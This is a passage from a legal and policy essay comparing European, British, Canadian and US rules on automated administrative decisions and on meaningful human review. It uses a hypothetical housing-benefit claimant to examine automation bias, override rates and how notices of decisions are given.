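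If a tax authority calculates a fraud score and a benefit office stops payments whenever the score is high, the score could itself count as the decision under the Court's reasoning, even though a benefits official signs the letter. The judgment concerned a private agency and contracts with banks, so extending it to two public bodies is an inference, though a fairly natural one. The Court also did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. A public body that claims its officials only consult a score should at least be able to show how often they have departed from it.

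A claimant's data protection rights may therefore begin when a program produces the score, before there is a letter she can challenge in an administrative court.

### What the statute allows

Sweden has the simplest rule permitting automation. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. Agencies don't need a separate statute for each benefit or permit, and the section does not exclude cases that need judgment. Municipalities gained a similar power only in July 2022, through an amendment to the Local Government Act. Agencies must still be objective and proportionate and give reasons, so a court can strike down a crude automated decision for its content, even though the agency was free to automate it.

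Germany requires much more. Under section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment and a legal provision permits the automation, for which a general power to run a scheme is not enough. Ferrari Zumbini connects this caution with widespread mistrust of how the state handles data, and cites the constitution of the state of Bremen, which places people above technology and machines.

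German practice is less strict than Section 35a suggests, however. Tax assessments and social benefits, which account for most bulk decisions, fall under separate codes that allow full automation unless something about the case gives reason for an official to handle it. Section 35a therefore matters mainly for other administrative decisions, such as those on permits and licences.

Other countries regulate sector by sector. In Estonia, the statute on each subject grants the power to automate, although a reform of the general procedure law is in preparation. Dutch authorities may largely decide for themselves whether to use algorithms as support, within general principles of good administration and data protection law. Ferrari Zumbini describes the British approach as "negative authorisation", meaning that public bodies may use AI unless doing so breaches human rights law, data protection law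 or the common law's requirements of legality, fairness and rationality. Italy's AI law of September 2025, by contrast, allows public administrations to use AI only to support their work, and the person who decides remains solely responsible. Its wording seems to rule out an AI system that refuses a claim by itself.

### Whether the case calls for discretion

An official has discretion when the law lets them choose between several outcomes. For example, if the office "may" pay benefit above the income limit in cases of hardship, two officials could decide the same claim differently and both act lawfully. An official has no discretion if the office must refuse everyone with an income over €1,800.

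German law distinguishes discretion over a rule's consequence from a margin of assessment over whether its conditions are met. An examiner who judges whether a candidate's answer is good enough has such a margin, and a court will not simply replace her mark with its own. Section 35a rules out full automation where either discretion or a margin of assessment exists. A vague word in a statute does not by itself create a margin, since German courts usually decide for themselves what such words mean. A program that applies a vague word may therefore pass the test in section 35a but still apply the word incorrectly.

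Finland's rules, in force since 1 May 2023, make the same idea easier to apply. An authority may automate a matter if it has assessed in advance that nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. In a housing office, for example, an official could judge whether a family's circumstances amount to hardship, and the program could then do the arithmetic and issue the decision. People must write the processing rules beforehand on the basis of the law, so authorities cannot use machine-learned models. A person who does not get what she asked for must be able to request a free internal review, which an official must decide. Before the system goes live, the authority must adopt a formal decision to deploy it.

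A 2021 law in the Spanish region of Aragon prohibits automated acts where the authority must apply subjective criteria. On 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the constitution, upheld a law that gave administrations more room for fully automated decisions, but attached conditions. An administration may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the body responsible for it. The Council reasoned that this body must master the system well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to her. For the same reason, an algorithm whose workings must stay secret cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

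Developers train and test many learned models, then leave the weights unchanged until the next version. The ban on self-revision does not seem to apply to these models, but a body using one would still have to be able to explain its results, which may be the harder condition to meet.

An authority that tests for discretion by asking only whether its program exercises any will tend to answer no, because the programmers, like the designers of the Dutch student grants system, already exercised it when they wrote the program. The authority should compare the statute with the program and list every point at which someone chose between two readings of the statute.

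### How serious the effect is

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied to companies and public bodies throughout the EU since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to the decisions it covers, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether a person had to invoke this right. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if no one has objected.

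Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Public bodies can seldom use the contract exception, and consent is doubtful when someone who needs housing benefit has no other office to turn to. In practice they depend on authorisation by law, and that law must include suitable measures to protect the person's rights. Where a body relies on contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and the right to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the legislator chooses the measures, so the protection varies from country to country. The Netherlands, for instance, has a general exemption for automated decisions necessary for a legal duty or a public task, but it does not cover decisions based on profiling, which means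 using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

Almost all benefit decisions are significant enough for Article 22. In its 2018 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, listed granting or denying child or housing benefit as an example of a legal effect.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now reversed the default in Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, have generally allowed solely automated decisions, provided that safeguards are in place. The responsible body must give people information about significant decisions taken this way, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A significant decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect, including a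 favourable one such as an award of benefit.

A ban remains on automating significant decisions based even partly on special categories of personal data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. The body may automate these decisions only if the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data involved, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract. The ban matters in the benefits system because a disability claim can hardly avoid medical information, although a housing claim may involve only rent and income.

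The police operate under a variant of these rules that covers only decisions with adverse effects. A force may omit the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The government may add to the safeguards by regulation, with Parliament's approval, but may not use that power to amend the article that lists them.

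Canada's rules for automated decisions depend on how severe the likely effects are. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, binds federal departments and covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels. These range from level I, where the likely effects are brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. A system at level I or II may decide without an official's direct involvement. At levels III and IV, an official must make the final decision, and other requirements, including outside review of the system, become stricter.

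The US federal government also classifies systems by their consequences. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Like the Canadian directive, the memorandum covers systems that only advise. But it excludes software that follows only human-written rules, whatever its impact, so it would not cover the program that joined Anna Novak's record to a stranger's.

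| Rules | Basic position | Main condition | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Permission in limited cases | Specific legal provision; no discretion or margin of assessment | January 2017 |
| Finland | Permission in limited cases | Nothing left that needs individual consideration; rules written by people | May 2023 |
| Sweden, section 28 | General permission | Ordinary duties of good administration | July 2018 |
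| GDPR, Article 22 | Ban with exceptions | Law with suitable safeguards, contract or explicit consent | May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Permission with safeguards | Information, representations, human intervention, right to contest | February 2026 |
| Canada, federal directive | Graded by impact | Official takes the final decision at levels III and IV | April 2019 |
| US, M-25-21 | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | Testing, monitoring, oversight, appeal | April 2025 |

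Finland, Sweden and Germany are also bound by Article 22. Sweden's Section 28 authorises automation but lists no safeguards, so a Swedish agency has to be able to point to other provisions, such as those on hearing the person and on appeal, to show that Swedish law suitably protects people's rights.

### Whether the official's part is real

Article 22 of the GDPR and its British successors apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A public body can therefore avoid them by involving an official before the decision letter goes out, and it has an incentive to make that official's role as small and cheap as possible.

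Under the Working Party's 2018 guidelines, a controller, meaning the body that determines why and how personal data are processed, cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The involvement has to be meaningful, which requires someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. UK statute now defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

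With the approval of both houses of Parliament, the minister can adjust the British definition by making regulations that declare that certain kinds of case do, or do not, involve a person meaningfully. Regulations could close a loophole by declaring that a click on "confirm" never counts as meaningful involvement, but they could also create one by declaring that it does. The threshold for human involvement is much lower for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision is not entirely automated if an official has that opportunity but never uses it.

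*SCHUFA* also limits what a public body gains by adding a token official. If the official follows a score nearly every time, a court may treat the score itself as the decision, and no person took part in calculating it. Canada and the United States avoid much of this problem because their rules also cover systems that only support decisions, so a department gains little by adding a nominal reviewer. That seems the better design for public bodies, because it is hard to establish afterwards how much attention an official paid to a file, and the person affected was not there to see it.

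### The EU rules as of December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The AI part is now law, but the data protection part is not.

The AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus postpones duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Most of the Act's transparency duties kept their original date, including the duty to disclose that someone is dealing with an AI system.

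An annex to the AI Act lists particular uses of AI as high-risk, among them assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and examining applications for asylum or visas. This classification is narrower than Ferrari Zumbini's description, which covers the AI systems of public administrations in general. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the housing office's program would probably fall outside it, as it falls outside the American memorandum. Article 22 does not distinguish between fixed rules and learned models, and it remains in force despite the delay to the AI Act.

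The data protection part of the proposal would amend Article 22. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. It also wanted to loosen the contract exception. At present, a lender may struggle to show that full automation is necessary if its staff could read the applications. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

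In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, sets out the main objection. She argues that if the necessity test depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it. The Commission's case is that a test no one can be sure of passing deters useful automation, and that the safeguards would remain.

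The governments of the member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, changed course during 2026. Their first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February, deleted the Commission's change, as *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported at the time. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion. But the change returned in April in a milder form. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. Recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble, would still give the Commission much of what it wanted for contracts by clarifying that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation was not the only way to take it.

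The governments' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament, where members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, should adopt its own in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Only then can the two sides negotiate a final text, and Article 22 applies in its existing wording until they finish. The dispute over contracts matters less to public bodies than to banks and insurers, because public bodies rely mostly on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the Commission proposed to keep.

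### Novak's claim under German and British rules

Suppose Novak's country has adopted the wording of section 35a for housing benefit. (Germany handles this benefit under its social code, with the looser rule described above.) Her refusal letter is a decision, so the office needs a provision that allows full automation of housing benefit decisions. If parliament never passed one, the program may not refuse her claim without an official's involvement, however accurate it is.

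If such a provision exists, the office next checks whether the decision involves discretion. The €1,800 limit leaves no room for discretion, so the program may apply it. If there were a hardship clause, an official would have to decide claims from people over the limit, but the program could still grant claims from people below it.

The rule that matches records by name and date of birth easily passes this test. Whether two register entries belong to one person is a question of fact with a single right answer, and answering it involves no discretion. Section 35a keeps programs from making legal judgments, but it does not ensure that their data are correct. A neighbouring provision of the same Act helps somewhat, because it requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to take account of significant facts that the person has supplied and that the automated process would miss. If Novak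 had written on the form that she had one job and earned €1,100, the office would have had to consider her statement before relying on the register's figure instead. A form with no space for such a statement would defeat the purpose of this duty.

The office must also satisfy Article 22, because the refusal has a legal effect and no official took part. The statute that permits the automation must therefore also contain suitable safeguards. A free objection procedure in which an official makes the decision would partly meet this requirement, provided that the official can consider information outside the register.

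The British rules allow the office to automate the refusal. Although it is a significant decision, Articles 22A to 22D don't require a special statute before a program may take it. The law on the benefit must still give the office the power to use a computer, and if that law gave officials discretion, ordinary public law would stop them from replacing it with a rigid rule. The ban doesn't apply here because names, birth dates and incomes are not special categories of data. If Novak had claimed a disability supplement, the ban would have covered her health data, and the office would have needed either her explicit consent or both a basis in law and a substantial public interest.

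As it is, the program may lawfully refuse her that same night. The office must then tell her about the automated decision and enable her to respond, reach an official and contest the result. The Act does not require the office to do any of this before the refusal takes effect, so Novak may be without the money while she uses her rights.

The position is less clear if the office uses decision support and a caseworker confirms Novak's refusal. If the caseworker's involvement counts as meaningful, the four safeguards do not apply and she has only ordinary review and appeal. It is hard to argue that his involvement was meaningful, because he saw only one figure from one register. The office would do better to provide the safeguards either way, since it already has to run a review procedure for benefit claimants.

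## Giving the human reviewer the means to change the outcome

The caseworker who confirmed Anna Novak's refusal could formally have rejected the program's recommendation. But he saw only a single figure, had forty other recommendations to get through that morning, and had no reason to think his section head would approve of him slowing down. The housing office would have to change what he sees, how long he has and how his managers treat him to make his review a real check.

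### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs authority, competence, time and information from outside the system. He also needs to know that nobody will penalise him for overriding the system's decision or recommendation.

Reviewers who have the authority to override an automated decision may still rarely use it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a program that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the program, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers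 changed fewer than one in a hundred of the program's classifications.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but targets rewarded the number issued, and many staff processed them without a proper review. The EDPS therefore adds the condition that reviewers must be trying to protect the people affected, which an employer can undermine by setting monthly targets.

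A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the automated system. A caseworker may know housing law thoroughly but not know that the program matches people by name and date of birth. He would then have no reason to check whether a record belongs to someone else who shares both.

A reviewer needs independent information, such as Novak's wage slips, even when the program explains its decision. "Income €2,500, limit €1,800" clearly explains why the program refused the claim, but it repeats the wrong income figure.

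### How the rules cover these needs

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and will apply from December 2027 to those that assess benefit or visa claims. The consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, deals mainly with design. Providers must design systems that people can oversee effectively, and must either build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

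In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 on what makes human involvement meaningful. The draft's five criteria appear in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO (2026) took comments until 29 May. In mid-November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

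The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* of May 2026 is the most practical of the three documents. It is a self-assessment tool and creates no legal duties. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, but any public body could use it.

| Need | AI Act, Article 14 | ICO draft | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Reviewer has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Job description states the power to override; operators can halt the whole system |
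| Competence | Overseers understand the system's capacities and limits and stay aware of automation bias | Reviewer has the training to understand its logic, outputs, limits and risks | Training uses known failures; operators sometimes decide without the system |
| Information | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Reviewer considers the relevant data and factors | Plain-language reasons, confidence scores and traceable grounds |
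| Time | Nothing specific | Review comes while the outcome can still change | Maximum workload per shift; no other tasks during oversight |
| No penalty | Nothing specific | Not among the five criteria | No reprisal for halting the system |

Article 14 is weakest on the conditions in which reviewers work. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite contrary information, and calls on providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company that supplies a scoring tool does not decide how many files a benefit office gives each official. A separate article of the Act obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though "support" is vague. Levitina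 (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues more broadly that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of overseers within an organisation.

The British draft is stricter about individual cases. A reviewer should meet the criteria for every decision about a person, so an office cannot check one file in twenty and count the other nineteen as human decisions. Designing the program or entering the data does not count as involvement in its decisions. The office should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

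The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) goes further on what information the reviewer should have when someone requests a review of an automated decision. The reviewer should have the original facts as well as the data the system used, and should consider any new evidence from the person affected. An official who followed this guidance would have to look at Novak's wage slips.

But one passage in the ICO draft could leave her without these protections. The regulator does not think a system makes its own decision when it only applies a simple rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An office might argue that its €1,800 limit is such a rule. But the ICO lists refusal of a benefit as a typical decision with legal effect, and joining two income records involves more than applying a limit.

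The regulator previously placed more emphasis on reviewers' fear of being penalised. According to Data Protection Report (2019), a law blog, the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident they would not suffer for overriding an AI system. It also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

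Even a reviewer with all of these things may not notice that the system is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight, and assesses whether research supports them.

Twenty of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that an official keeps discretion. These include documents on American tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again or whether a child will have to leave home because of abuse or neglect. The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green's first objection to all three kinds of policy is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them.

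Much of this evidence concerns automation bias. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The caseworker who confirmed Novak's refusal did not quite make either error, because he never received the wage slips that contradicted it. If he had seen them and still confirmed the refusal, he would have made an error of commission.

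The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Green reports that police officers in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got a more complicated result from three experiments in the Netherlands that were closer to public administration. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, which they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result, but participants followed a prediction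 of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it occurred with both human and algorithmic advice.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, and this time the researchers found no selective adherence. They had run the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If the scandal did have this effect, it may fade.

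These findings are consistent with the mammogram study. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to a machine than to an expert, and people can follow bad advice from both. For a housing office, that comparison matters less than whether its caseworkers would have decided correctly without any advice.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discriminatory recommendations, in which one group of participants received no advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a proxy for job performance. They also received a small loan, tripled it through an investment, and chose how much to pay back.

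The researchers then trained models to predict the results. A "generic" model for each task used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out both characteristics. 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model, and a third had the generic model and a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

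Participants followed the discriminatory recommendations as often as the fair ones, despite being warned. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic model. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, since both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their compatriots. According to a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

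The participants took part online for a few euros and did not work in benefit offices. They earned more if they picked applicants who performed well, and the generic model was the more accurate one on the data the researchers used to build it, so following it could be a sensible way to earn money. The experiment therefore resembles a firm more than a tax office, although a tax office with targets for recovered money might be similar. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

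Language models that summarise case files add a further difficulty, because the official may never open the file. In 2025 the UK Home Office reported on a pilot in which such a tool summarised asylum interviews and saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. The Home Office removed 9 per cent of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. A caseworker can spot an omission only by checking the summary against the transcript, which uses up some of the time saved.

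Explanations do not reliably keep reviewers from over-relying on automated recommendations. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research has found that explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. An office therefore has to test its explanations on its own staff.

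### Justifying a system before using it

Green's second objection is political. When a government promises that a person will check every output, the public and the courts more easily accept a system they might otherwise have rejected, and leaders can let the reviewer take the blame when the system fails.

His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts rearrest, when sentencing offenders. The court knew of concerns about the tool's accuracy and bias, so it required a written warning and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at them if the scores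 may not change any.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. In a written report, the agency would first consider whether the use is unacceptable at any level of accuracy, as he thinks police facial recognition is. It would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, officials should decide alone. In mixed cases, officials should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

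An agency that plans to rely on reviewers would also have to show that the reviewers can oversee the system effectively. Green suggests testing how well people and the system perform together, first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. The agency would publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. He takes Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model, where city departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

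This would be slow, and a council may not be much better than a reviewer at judging an algorithm. But a council can refuse the whole system, whereas a caseworker can only refuse one recommendation at a time. The proposal would have suited the housing office quite well, because a test with realistic files would probably have shown that caseworkers who see only the register's total cannot find a mistake in it.

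### The case for designing and testing review

Defenders of human review can reply that much of the evidence against it comes from badly designed review. In several of the studies, reviewers had to predict things they could not look up, such as whether a defendant would be arrested again. An official checking Novak's income can look it up, provided he has her wage slips. The slips give him better evidence than the program has, so he does not need to be better at weighing evidence.

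Green himself treats how good human review can be as an open empirical question. He cites an evaluation of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The housing office could do this by showing the caseworker the wage slips and asking him to work out the income before showing him the program's figure.

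The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias. It also recommends having two people check critical decisions. They can work in sequence, or they can judge the case separately without knowing each other's answer, so that neither defers to the other. But two officials who both see only the figure of €2,500 will probably make the same mistake.

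Green doubts that these measures can fully solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt algorithms because they outperform staff, then ask those same staff to review the results. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. His scepticism seems right for predictions, but less so for facts that an official can verify. In both cases, an office should measure how well its reviewers perform. The ICO's draft criteria define "meaningful", which Green found lacking a definition in 2022, but they describe the reviewer's position, and a reviewer could meet all five and still miss most errors.

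### What an override rate can reveal

The simplest measure is how often reviewers override the system. Suppose the housing office's program recommends an outcome in 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. If reviewers override 5 recommendations, at least 45 errors remain, even if every override was correct. If only 3 overrides were correct, 47 errors remain and the reviewers have added 2 new ones.

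In general, if *E* is the number of errors the system makes, *c* the number that reviewers correct, and *h* the number of correct results they spoil, the number of wrong results at the end is

*E* − *c* + *h*

The table applies this to four invented arrangements, each with the same 1,000 claims and 50 errors.

| Review | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Wrong results at the end |
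|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Passive reviewers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Eager reviewers with poor information | 68 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Reviewers with wage slips and time | 45 | 40 | 5 | 15 |

The eager reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturn 4 per cent of the correct recommendations. Because 950 recommendations are correct and only 50 are wrong, they fix 30 errors but introduce 38. When a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, review improves accuracy only if the share of correct results that reviewers wrongly overturn is less than one-nineteenth of the share of errors they catch. This condition becomes stricter as the system becomes more accurate.

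Some mistakes are worse than others, but the count weights them all equally. Wrongly refusing a tenant her rent money may do more harm than wrongly paying another tenant for a month. An office could reasonably accept some loss of accuracy if its reviewers mostly turned wrongful refusals into awards.

Overrides can go wrong, as they have in American courts. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Many judges were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

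An override rate therefore needs to be read alongside an estimate of the system's error rate. In Spain, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, according to an external audit cited by the EDPS. If the system was wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the officers may have been overriding it too often, but if it was wrong in 20 per cent, they missed at least three-quarters of its errors. The Polish figure has the same limitation, although what happened in the job centres makes it less likely that overrides were rare because the program was accurate. If the program misclassified one person in twenty, fewer than 10 overrides per 1,000 people would leave more than 40 errors uncorrected.

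For the same reason, a minimum override quota would be a mistake. Reviewers who have to reject 5 per cent of recommendations will reject that many whether or not the recommendations are wrong. If a system needs frequent correction, the EDPS advises institutions not to use it until they have fixed it.

### Minutes per case and planted errors

An office can estimate in advance whether its reviewers have time to review. The caseworker had 41 recommendations to handle in a morning, or just under six minutes for each if the morning was four hours long. Suppose a proper check takes twelve minutes: two to read the claim, seven to compare the register with the wage slips, and three to record the reasons. He could then check 20 claims in the morning. An office that gives him 41 has in effect decided that he will check either about half of them or all of them inadequately.

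The average also doesn't show the extra work an override requires. Confirming may take one click, while overriding may require a written justification and a supervisor's approval. Green mentions both requirements as practices that still need evaluation. If they add twenty minutes and the manager counts closed cases, the caseworker falls nearly two cases behind with each override, so the office unintentionally penalizes him for overriding. It could ask for a short reason when he confirms as well, and exclude the time he spends on overrides from his productivity figures.

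Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of harmless bags. To test whether they are still paying attention, Threat Image Projection software occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into an image and immediately tells the screener whether they found it. The EDPS recommends testing people who oversee automated decisions in a similar way, by planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly they respond, as long as the test doesn't harm anyone.

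The housing office could estimate how many errors its caseworkers miss without reopening every file. It could add 40 invented claims with known errors to their queue and block the letters those claims would generate. If caseworkers catch 4 of the 40, their detection rate is about 10 per cent. Suppose they also made 5 overrides among the 1,000 real claims, and a careful second check confirms that all 5 were right. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 50 errors among the real claims, and about 45 got through.

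With only 40 planted claims, the estimate is rough. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent, so the real number of errors could be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 180. More planted claims would narrow the range. The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. If someone invents a tenant with an income of €25,000 a month, caseworkers will easily catch the error, and the office will overestimate how well they do with people like Novak. The office should also plant correct recommendations to find out how many its caseworkers wrongly change.

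The office can combine this with checks on real decisions. The EDPS suggests a defined sampling rate, such as 10 per cent of decision logs, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Sampling can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but if the office samples decisions after issuing them, it finds the errors only after they have affected someone.

### Whether a human decision is the right goal

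The arithmetic of overrides lends some support to a more basic objection, which the American legal scholar Aziz Huq raised in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examined several possible grounds for a general right to have a human decide one's case, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and concluded that none justified it. Human officials also make mistakes, and their reasoning can be hard to inspect. Huq preferred a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

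A risk score is statistically calibrated if its predictions match what happens. Of every 100 families it scores at a 20 per cent risk of fraud, about 20 should have committed fraud. A court could order an agency to test this and correct the model, and the correction would apply to everyone the model scores. A right to a human reviewer, by contrast, might give each family only six minutes of a tired official's time.

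Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but argues that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics or context. Under a hardship clause, for example, someone has to decide whether a tenant caring for a dying parent should get benefit above the limit, and calibration can't settle what counts as hardship.

Novak's case involves no such judgment, but it still shows what a right to a good system leaves out. The matching rule is wrong in only 0.1 per cent of claims, so a program with no other fault would pass most accuracy tests, and she would still get nothing. She needs someone, or possibly a better program, to compare the register with her wage slips before she misses her rent, more than she needs a human to have decided her claim in the first place.

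The housing office could therefore stop giving every claim the same amount of review. Checking all 100,000 claims at twelve minutes each would take 20,000 hours a year, the work of about a dozen full-time staff. Checking only the 1,000 claims with a double match on name and date of birth would take 200 hours. A reviewer who has the wage slips and catches 80 per cent of errors would correct 80 of the 100 wrongly joined claims before the letters go out. Child maintenance would still be counted twice until someone corrected the rule.

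## Telling people what was decided and why

Even if reviewers correct 80 of the 100 wrongly joined claims, the other 20 claimants still get refusal letters. They can object, but whether they do depends largely on what the office tells them. A tenant told only that she is ineligible has nothing to compare with her wage slips.

### What a notice must contain

A notice is the message in which a public body informs someone of its decision. To contest the decision, the person needs to know five things:

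1. whether a system took the decision, or advised the official who did
2. which data about her it used, and where they came from
3. which legal rule the office applied
4. how the rule and the data led to the result
5. how to object, and by when

Administrative law has long required authorities to give some explanation of their decisions. German authorities must generally state the essential factual and legal reasons for a written decision, but the law exempts decisions issued in large numbers or with automatic equipment if the circumstances do not call for reasons. That exemption made more sense when an official had to type the reasons than it does now that a program can print individual reasons in 100,000 letters at almost no extra cost.

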